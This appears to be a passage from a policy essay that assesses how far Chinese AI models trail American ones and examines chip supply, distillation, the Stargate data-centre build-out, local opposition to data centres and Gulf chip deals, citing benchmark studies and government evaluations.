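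R1 was a poor test of either view because it couldn't show what tight controls would do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first American rules. Washington didn't ban the H800 until October 2023.

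DeepSeek's models were evidence of Chinese technical skill. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that V3 came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a combined set of tests. With R1, DeepSeek then reproduced a new American technique within months.

### How a gap in months is calculated

Estimates of how far China trails usually start from test scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when people could first use a proprietary model that scored at least as well as the open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was 95.

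Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The model scored 337 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days after Kimi's release. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, then drops.

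The gap at release also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting from then would cut the gap to 52 days.

A small difference in score can change the estimated gap between Chinese and American models by months. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. If Kimi had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have only matched OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and the gap would have been more than eight months. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a difference of 1.6 points could easily be noise. An average over many models is less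 sensitive to this noise, and Epoch found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 analysis.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It used a method borrowed from school examinations, which treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance of solving easier ones.

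V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's closest American equivalent was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, April 2026 | American lead over China, in remarks about Anthropic's Mythos | 3–6 months |
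| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against public US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open against best closed models, broad index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against closed models, broad index | 3 months |

Two parts of the US government produced the first two figures within three weeks of each other. CAISI's is better supported, because CAISI published its scores and chose its tests before seeing the results. Its mission includes helping to secure American leadership in AI, so it isn't neutral, but choosing the tests in advance limited how much it could favour American models.

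The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, rather than eight. It scored 96% on one mathematics competition, the same as GPT-5.5. But on a private test built by CAISI, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

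Developers can train on public tests deliberately, or accidentally when the questions end up in the data they collect. They can also concentrate on the skills that well-known tests measure. American developers can do both as well, so public tests understate the gap only if Chinese developers benefit more from these practices, as the results on private tests suggest they do.

Most of these studies compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Amazon's Ergo is an open American model, and Alibaba offers some of its strongest models only as a service. The best open models have mostly been Chinese since R1, so the comparison is a fair approximation, but it leaves out any better Chinese model with unpublished weights.

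It also leaves out models that labs have not released to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and Raschka warns that American labs may have reached a given score privately before releasing a model that achieved it. The true gap could therefore be wider than the published one. But Chinese labs also have unreleased models, and no outsider has measured the unreleased models on either side.

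A model's general score can hide a major weakness in a particular skill, as Kimi K3 showed. Its release caused alarm in Silicon Valley, and Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to write attacks. The leading American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

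The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capability. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that Kimi could break into a well-run company. The institutes called the results preliminary.

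A model that is behind can also do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch had placed the same model six to seven months behind in hacking. A gap in months shows who is likely to gain a capability first, but defenders also need to know when attackers will have it.

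There is no clear sign that the gap is closing steadily. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, reported that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Raschka's figures at release also shrank, from 130 days for R1 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But Epoch's average rose from three months to four, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. The number of Chinese companies near the front has changed more clearly. CAISI rated a Moonshot model the best in China in November 2025 and a DeepSeek model the best the following April.

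### Chips made, smuggled and rented

China's position is much weaker in compute than in models. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on 2028 cited an analysis of the production plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. According to that analysis, Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China's share would fall even if Huawei made more chips, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

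Two shortages hold Chinese chipmakers back. They can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on a chip, and they can't yet make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that an AI chip doesn't sit idle. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared Huawei's chip with Nvidia's on performance and price, but the 2026 projection suggests that making enough chips is the harder problem.

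However, Huawei's output is a poor guide to what Chinese labs can use, because it leaves out chips from other Chinese makers, Nvidia chips bought legally, smuggled chips and rented ones. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone also understates American supply, since Google and Amazon design their own chips. American officials and news reports have alleged that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that the US bans from sale to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring such chip rentals under the export rules, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

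Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who say that a lack of chips is holding them back, and dismisses claims that the export controls are useless as attempts by officials and state media to influence Washington. The executives may also be trying to influence Washington, since they would like to buy more American chips. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview, before R1 made his company famous, that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and the production figures support his claim.

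This shortage has affected models less than the difference in compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch thinks took more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi, scored slightly lower. Epoch labels its estimates for the two American models speculative, but even if they are several times too high, the Chinese lab got a similar result with much less compute.

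Compute still matters. A lab that follows others can skip experiments they have already tried, and methods improve, so the same result takes less compute each year. Estimates of training compute also leave out the chips labs need to serve customers and run experiments. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, expects the long-term contest to depend more on economics than on ability, because only revenue pays for further investment.

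Controls may also have affected how Chinese developers work. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied language-model code repositories to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 a week for each repository associated with China, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for each one associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. Both changes fit the idea that restrictions pushed China towards open, efficient models. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and that alone would have set off a wave of work on language models.

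### What distillation can explain

American labs say instead that China keeps up with so few chips by copying their models through distillation. Besides the fraudulent accounts it says it found, Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" on which China's labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a way to avoid building one's own training data. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. The practice is real, and a lab short of chips would very likely use it.

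Nobody has publicly shown how many months distillation saves. The number of fraudulent accounts doesn't show this, because the value of the answers depends on how a lab uses them. Anthropic itself says that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it to make R1, although DeepSeek may have used other outputs from American models.

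Test results offer some indirect evidence of copying. A copied model should do best on tasks for which its developer could collect many good answers, and worse on unusual ones. That fits V4 Pro's strong mathematics and weak results on CAISI's private test. It may also fit Kimi K3's poor results in hacking, which The Decoder suggested distillation might explain. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so there would be fewer answers to copy. But a model would show the same strengths and weaknesses if its lab had trained it heavily for well-known tests, or couldn't afford long training on difficult practical tasks.

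Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has a score of 55, combining ten tests, on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. Willison noted that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, did better. If distillation explains most of China's progress, Chinese labs should have trouble getting ahead of the models they copy. The result doesn't rule out distillation, since Moonshot could have combined what it learned from several American models, but it makes it less likely that copying is all Moonshot can do.

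### Can America gain a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic argues that if Washington and its allies stop the smuggling, the renting and the distillation, they may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its good scenario, a breakthrough that American labs make in 2028 doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. In its bad scenario, Washington fails to act, Chinese models remain a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by deploying them faster.

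The forecast has a plausible mechanism. AI increasingly helps to build the next AI, so a lab with more chips can run more experiments and discover better methods, which let it get more out of each chip. An advantage in compute would then grow over time. The bottom of Anthropic's range is a twelve-month lead. CAISI estimated that the lead was already eight months in the spring of 2026, and adding four more seems reasonable. Starting from Raschka's figure of three months, though, the United States would have to quadruple its lead.

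Anthropic doesn't derive the figure from its evidence on compute. It cites a study estimating that America would have roughly 11 times China's compute if the restrictions were tightened, but Parrack put the existing advantage at about nine to one. If those two numbers are comparable, closing the loopholes would change the ratio very little. The projections cited by Astral Codex Ten, in which smuggling removes about two thirds of the American advantage in new compute, imply a much larger effect. Estimating how many months enforcement would add to America's lead requires knowing which is closer to the truth and having a reliable way to convert compute into months. Judging by GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, an elevenfold difference in training compute can go with a gap of about half a year.

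Anthropic could answer that Moonshot reached that result partly by distilling American models, and that the gap would widen once this stopped. That may be true, which is why Anthropic's plan depends on both measures working. Stopping distillation may be harder, because a company that sells answers to millions of customers has to identify the few who are collecting them to train a competing model.

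One of the paper's supporting claims has become less convincing since May. Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba had withheld the weights of some of its Qwen models, but Moonshot then published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model yet, twelve days after it went on sale.

Anthropic's warnings about safety are better supported, although they don't depend on which country leads. Anthropic cites a CAISI finding that an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A criminal who downloads such a model can misuse it whether it is three or eighteen months behind the best American model. A longer American lead would give defenders more time to prepare for new abilities, but it wouldn't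 take existing models out of circulation.

### What Beijing wants

According to its official plans, China wants to use AI everywhere. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for the AI+ Initiative set a target penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They also call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", as Jin and colleagues note. The party leadership's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, endorsed the initiative and called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged China and the world to encourage open-source development.

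Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents link openness to three aims: more developers building on Chinese technology, Chinese influence over technical standards, and less dependence on foreign suppliers. None of these competitive aims requires China to build AGI first, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

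Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the fullest case for this reading in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He accepts that the two countries compete over technology, trade and military power, but he calls it a fiction that they are racing to a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence. Such a race would require the Chinese government to share that goal. Beijing's plans give little sign that it does, and neither do its actions, since it hasn't gathered the country's scarce chips into one project.

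The opposing view is that the Chinese government is competing seriously, whatever it thinks about superintelligence, because it wants self-sufficiency in chips and an AI-equipped army. According to Anthropic, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and the Chinese military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and they have the talent to stay within months of the leaders. The government could quickly take over a private lab's work if it decided that AGI mattered.

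A country that is behind in AI gives away little by publishing its models' weights, since the leader already has something better, and it gains users and developers. China's open releases therefore don't settle the matter in Ó hÉigeartaigh's favour, because even a state seeking a decisive advantage could share its strongest models with its rival while trailing. Openness would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions if a Chinese lab took the lead. A decision to keep the leading model secret, or to move the best chips from many companies to one, would be a strong sign that the government had begun to race.

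On the evidence up to December 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the race to superintelligence, and his critics are right that China is competing hard over AI more generally. These positions are compatible, and they lead to different policies only when someone treats evidence of the wider competition, such as a Chinese military contract or a new chip subsidy, as proof that Beijing is sprinting towards superintelligence.

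### Which versions of the argument hold up

The China argument has the best support when it is about diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Diffusion is Beijing's stated policy, and China leads in open models. On 3 December Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. American and Chinese researchers work with Chinese open models at similar rates, according to Jin and colleagues, though the models rarely appear in American patents. This gives American companies a reason to release better open models or sell cheaper ones, but it has little bearing on whether a lab should train a larger closed model sooner.

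Supporters of reaching AGI first can show that Chinese labs are close enough to matter, but they can't show that the Chinese government is trying to build it. Their best argument doesn't depend on the government's intentions, because if a private Chinese lab built AGI for commercial reasons, the Communist Party could still take control of it, and the harm that Amodei fears would follow. They would still have to show that a Chinese lab could overtake the Americans with a small fraction of their chips, which is harder than trailing them by a few months.

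The case for protecting the American lead in compute is also fairly strong, since chips are the input China most clearly lacks, though how much time this would gain is still a guess. The argument from competition is weakest when a company wants to relax a safeguard because China is "months behind". Published estimates of the gap range from under two months to ten months, depending on the test and the starting date, so a gain of a few weeks would be smaller than the differences between the estimates.

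## Stargate and the data-centre build-out as a national-security need, 2025–2026

American labs can get far more chips than their Chinese rivals, but they also need buildings to house the chips and electricity to run them. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The new company intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* said it would provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies".

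SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX supplied Stargate's first equity. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump promised executive orders to secure enough energy for the sites. Altman had presented the project to Trump as a way to beat China. The Japan Times described a 25-minute phone call a few days before the inauguration, in which Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during his term. Altman said the companies had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres so that they could get there before Chinese competitors.

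### What the companies have built

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer counted six Stargate sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin (Lehane, 2025). They had nearly 7 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity and would take more than $400 billion of investment over three years. One gigawatt is roughly enough to power a small American city. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026). The entire original Stargate commitment was also 10 GW.

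Much of this capacity is still under construction or only planned. The flagship campus in Abilene led the data centre projects then being built in Texas, worth a total of $89.5 billion, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. Work at Stargate Frontier, another Texas site, was also well advanced by October 2026. On 19 November the state allowed a supplier to install 620 gas engines there, with a total capacity of 2.6 GW (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*).

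Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis estimates that it may open a year or two late because of trouble supplying gas to its fuel cells, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).

Other companies pay much of the cost. Vantage Data Centers is building Frontier, and Oracle owns the chips in New Mexico. This lets OpenAI expand without raising all the money itself, but its partners and their lenders depend on OpenAI earning enough to pay the rent.

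### The electron gap

OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025) introduced the "Electron Gap", the difference between how much generating capacity China and the United States were adding. Lehane used the phrase in a letter to the White House science office dated 27 October. He wrote that China had added 429 GW in 2024, more than a third of the American grid, while the United States had added 51 GW. He asked the government to set a target of adding 100 GW a year. OpenAI's public summary of the letter called electrons "the new oil", and the company later cited the same gap to argue for more computing power for scientists.

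Lehane had many specific requests:

- a wider tax credit for chip factories that would also cover grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centres
- grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, to "counter the PRC"
- a national reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and other materials
- faster permits under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts
- shorter environmental reviews for projects on federal land, with agencies taking national security into account

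Some of this was already government policy. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for fast-tracking AI infrastructure, and a week before the letter the Energy Department had asked federal regulators to write standard rules for connecting very large users to the grid.

Nine days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might make borrowing for chips cheaper by providing a "backstop", a promise to cover lenders' losses. She withdrew the remark within hours. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

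Altman's denial was consistent with the letter, in which Lehane had asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers and not for OpenAI. But Altman did not mention the tax credit, which Lehane had asked Congress to extend to data centres to "lower the effective cost of capital" and reduce the risk to early investors. OpenAI was therefore still asking for public money to make its own expansion cheaper. Unlike a loan guarantee, which costs taxpayers money only if the borrower defaults, a tax credit costs them money on every project that qualifies.

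### What the comparison with China proves

China's electricity growth is real, but Lehane's figures need some care. The 51 GW that America added is 12% of what China added, though Lehane's "or 12%" apparently meant America's share of world growth. That would put world growth at only 425 GW, less than China added alone. Most of China's new capacity was also solar and wind, which generate less over a year than gas or nuclear plants with the same rating. The electricity supplies the whole Chinese economy, of which AI is a small part.

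A data centre's computing power depends on whichever runs out first, chips or electricity. Chinese labs are short of chips, so another power station does little for them. American labs have roughly nine times as much compute, by Parrack's estimate, and are more likely to run short of power. Lehane reported waits of more than two years for important grid equipment, and the delay in New Mexico supports his account. More American electricity would therefore probably widen the American lead, regardless of how many power stations China built in 2024.

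China's spare electricity would matter more if the country could obtain enough chips, because it could install them quickly and cheap power would let it afford to run less efficient ones. The electron gap is therefore a better argument for keeping chips from China than for subsidising power stations in America.

There are also cheaper ways to power data centres than an enormous national building programme. Lehane himself proposed letting a data centre connect before grid upgrades are finished if it agrees to use less power when demand is high. Other developers are bypassing the grid. Texas data centres now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas plants, according to Thomas, although the exhaust affects people who live nearby.

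### Who uses the capacity, and who would have paid for it

OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing power between customers and research. Lehane said it had more than 800 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing. He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", a separate set of data centres for defence and intelligence work, because the government's classified systems were short of AI chips. The main sites were evidently not meeting that need.

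Most of Stargate's value for national security is therefore indirect. The same model can help a student with homework and an analyst with intelligence reports, and subscriptions pay for research. Having hundreds of millions of free users is a success if the aim of competing with China is for the world to run on American technology, but if the aim is to build AGI first, those users mostly take up chips that researchers could be using.

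The project would probably have gone ahead without the argument about China. The companies had already completed their deal when Altman phoned Trump, and construction in Abilene had begun in 2024. Nine months after the call, Lehane expected OpenAI to secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule, although Washington had not yet acted on most of his requests. Investors may have been counting on favourable policy, but they went ahead before most of it was in place.

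OpenAI's best reply is that government help would speed up the projects. A delay of a year or two at one large site doesn't set the whole country back by that much, because the labs can use other sites in the meantime. This makes the delay less serious than it sounds, even if the American lead is only three to eight months. Anyone who cites China to justify a faster permit should estimate how much computing power the permit would bring forward, and Lehane did not.

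### Local opposition

Many Americans don't want a data centre near them. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls by the climate news site Heatmap that found registered voters evenly split in August 2025. By May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favour. Residents complain about electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 60% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said new data centres were bad for the country.

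A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August 2026 found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. Walker reported that officials of both parties have increasingly backed temporary bans on new projects.

State governments have been responding too. Texas stopped approving permits for data centre gas plants for two months in the autumn. The freeze may delay Chevron's final decision on a gas-powered site for Microsoft until 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing all data centre permits until the state has new safeguards. OpenAI has considered a new name for data centres, which Hale (2026) described in early November in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*.

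Politicians have used the China argument against limits on data-centre construction. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new data centres. Two Democratic senators objected on national-security grounds, and one of them, Mark Warner, warned that it would give China the edge. The argument is reasonable against a national moratorium, which would slow the growth of American computing power. It is much weaker against a single town's refusal, because the developer can usually build somewhere else, though that gets harder as more towns and states refuse.

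### The claim that China is behind it

In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and was partly "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television investor with a stake in a huge data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report, found that one of them had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reported that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit. Transformer reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, has also blamed a Chinese propaganda campaign for the opposition.

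There is good evidence that some Chinese groups have tried to influence the debate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, that used ChatGPT to write posts and draw comic strips blaming data centres for higher bills. The operators posed as Americans on X. But OpenAI found that most of the posts got little or no attention, and gave the operation the lowest rating on a scale of impact. OpenAI had an interest in discrediting opponents of data centres, so its conclusion that the campaign had little effect is more credible than a claim of success would have been.

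In August, X identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which were posting about AI and energy. The security firm Alethea found Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets spreading stories against data centres. Richards points out that much of this was accurate reporting taken from PBS, Reuters and other Western sources. Alethea told him it had not tried to measure the effect.

The strongest version of the claim comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute, which lobbies for the cryptocurrency industry, names Chinese state media and a network of American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. It also lists more than $2 billion that foreign donors have given to American advocacy groups, but the main donors it names are Swiss and British, and much of that money went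 to groups that work on many other causes. Several organisations named in the report denied Chinese funding or involvement. Representative Gooden's office (2026) has cited news reports of a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding, which could produce better evidence.

In September the institute's head of research, Sam Lyman, told a House subcommittee that Singham's network had been active in 21 campaigns in 14 states. He said these campaigns had contributed to ten moratoriums and to delays or cuts affecting $23.6 billion of proposed investment, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). The claim depends heavily on the word "contributed", since a group can join a campaign that would have won without it. The institute had counted at least 54 local moratoriums by May, so Lyman's ten are fewer than a fifth of the total. House Republicans cited another estimate that projects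 worth $45.8 billion had been delayed or obstructed in Virginia alone. Lyman also told the subcommittee that Americans had "genuine concerns" about data centres.

Researchers who track propaganda have found that opposition to data centres is mostly domestic. Graphika, which followed the debate on several platforms for a year, told WIRED that Americans were leading it (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*). Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had no need to make them.

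Local officials can check with the utility whether a data centre would raise a town's electricity bills, and the answer would be the same even if China were paying some of the protesters. In Utah, O'Leary agreed to shrink his project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state Senate raised concerns.

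## Gulf money and data centres, 2024–2026

While American towns were rejecting data centres, Gulf rulers offered land, energy and hundreds of billions of dollars. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want income from computing as oil becomes less profitable, and neither has to win a local vote before it builds. Both are also autocracies, so companies that say democracies must lead in AI have had to explain why they do business there.

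### The deals

The first of these Gulf deals came in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had used Huawei equipment. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The US government had been pressing G42 over its links to China, and the company promised to cut ties with its Chinese suppliers. Later Gulf deals also offered American technology in return for weaker ties to China.

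The largest deal came in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus there. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW data centre costing $30 billion, with its first 200 MW due in 2026. It was OpenAI's first large project outside the United States. In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

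CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) reports that Washington will allow the UAE 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the share that G42 or Oracle can buy at 100,000 a year, and projects that the site will reach its full gigawatt in early 2028 at a cost of $37.9 billion. That date is hard to reconcile with the 100,000-chip limit. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt can run roughly a million top-end chips. Newer chips draw more power, so the site would need fewer of them, but filling it at 100,000 a year would probably still take several years.

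Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced during the same presidential tour that it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It also made deals with the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's cloud business. CNAS valued the AI investments in the wider Saudi agreement at more than $80 billion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to Humain and G42.

Gulf money also went into the labs themselves. MGX, an Emirati investment fund that Tahnoun chairs, helped finance Stargate in the United States and holds shares in OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that MGX joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May, and describes MGX's stake in the company as probably small. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an earlier Anthropic round in September 2025.

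### Would China have supplied the Gulf?

Supporters of the chip sales argue that the Gulf states have the money and energy to build AI data centres whatever Washington decides. If American companies can't supply them, supporters say, Chinese companies will, and the region will run on Chinese technology, giving Beijing customers and influence. They conclude that selling to the Gulf benefits the United States by bringing the buyers into what CNAS calls "the U.S. orbit". The Trump administration took this view in May 2025, when it also repealed a Biden rule that capped chip sales to most countries.

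There is good evidence that the Gulf states were determined to build. The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, according to the German broadcaster DW. But the argument also depends on China having comparable chips to export in large numbers, and in 2025 it didn't. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. Even if each chip had matched an Nvidia H100, Huawei's entire output would have had a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE.

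Huawei's projected chip output for 2026 and 2027 is still only a few per cent of Nvidia's, and Chinese labs are short of chips themselves. Beijing might have sent some abroad anyway to gain influence, and it could have supplied a small showcase data centre, but not a campus measured in gigawatts.

The likely result of an American refusal in 2025 was therefore a smaller or later Gulf build-out with some Chinese equipment. That might still have been worse for the United States than a sale, but it was a much milder threat than supporters described, and it gave Washington a strong bargaining position. The six Gulf monarchies pledged more than $2 trillion of AI-related investment with the United States on condition that they gave up equivalent Chinese technology, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report. Buyers with a good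 Chinese alternative would have been less willing to accept such terms.

China is a more serious competitor in models. A ministry that wants software to read permit applications needs far fewer chips than a frontier lab, and it can download a capable Chinese model for free. Selling American chips to the Gulf doesn't prevent this, because Chinese open-weight models run on Nvidia hardware too.

The argument may become stronger with time. CNAS warned that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain outside American control, and a country that had built its data centres around Nvidia's chips would be harder for China to win over. That reliance on Nvidia may or may not last. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy rejected the idea of keeping China "addicted" to American technology, arguing that China buys a product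 only until it can make its own. The UAE has no chip industry to protect, so it may stay dependent for longer, but it could still switch to Huawei once Huawei had enough chips to sell.

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the American AI export drive as mainly a search for new markets, presented in the language of security. American companies are leasing other countries access to AI platforms rather than teaching them to build their own, and these systems are expensive to replace. A commercial motive doesn't make a sale bad for the United States, but it explains why the companies haven't dwelt on how few chips China could have offered.

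### Leaks, surveillance and control

China could benefit from chips in the Gulf if someone smuggled them out or if a Chinese company used them remotely through an intermediary. Smuggling should be easier to detect than remote use at a large site, where inspectors can count the machines. Remote use leaves the chips in place, so stopping it depends on the data centre's operator checking its customers and reporting honestly. G42's promise to break with China is a safeguard only if somebody can verify it. CNAS supported the Gulf partnerships but noted in July 2025, two months after the announcements, that officials were still working out the security measures.

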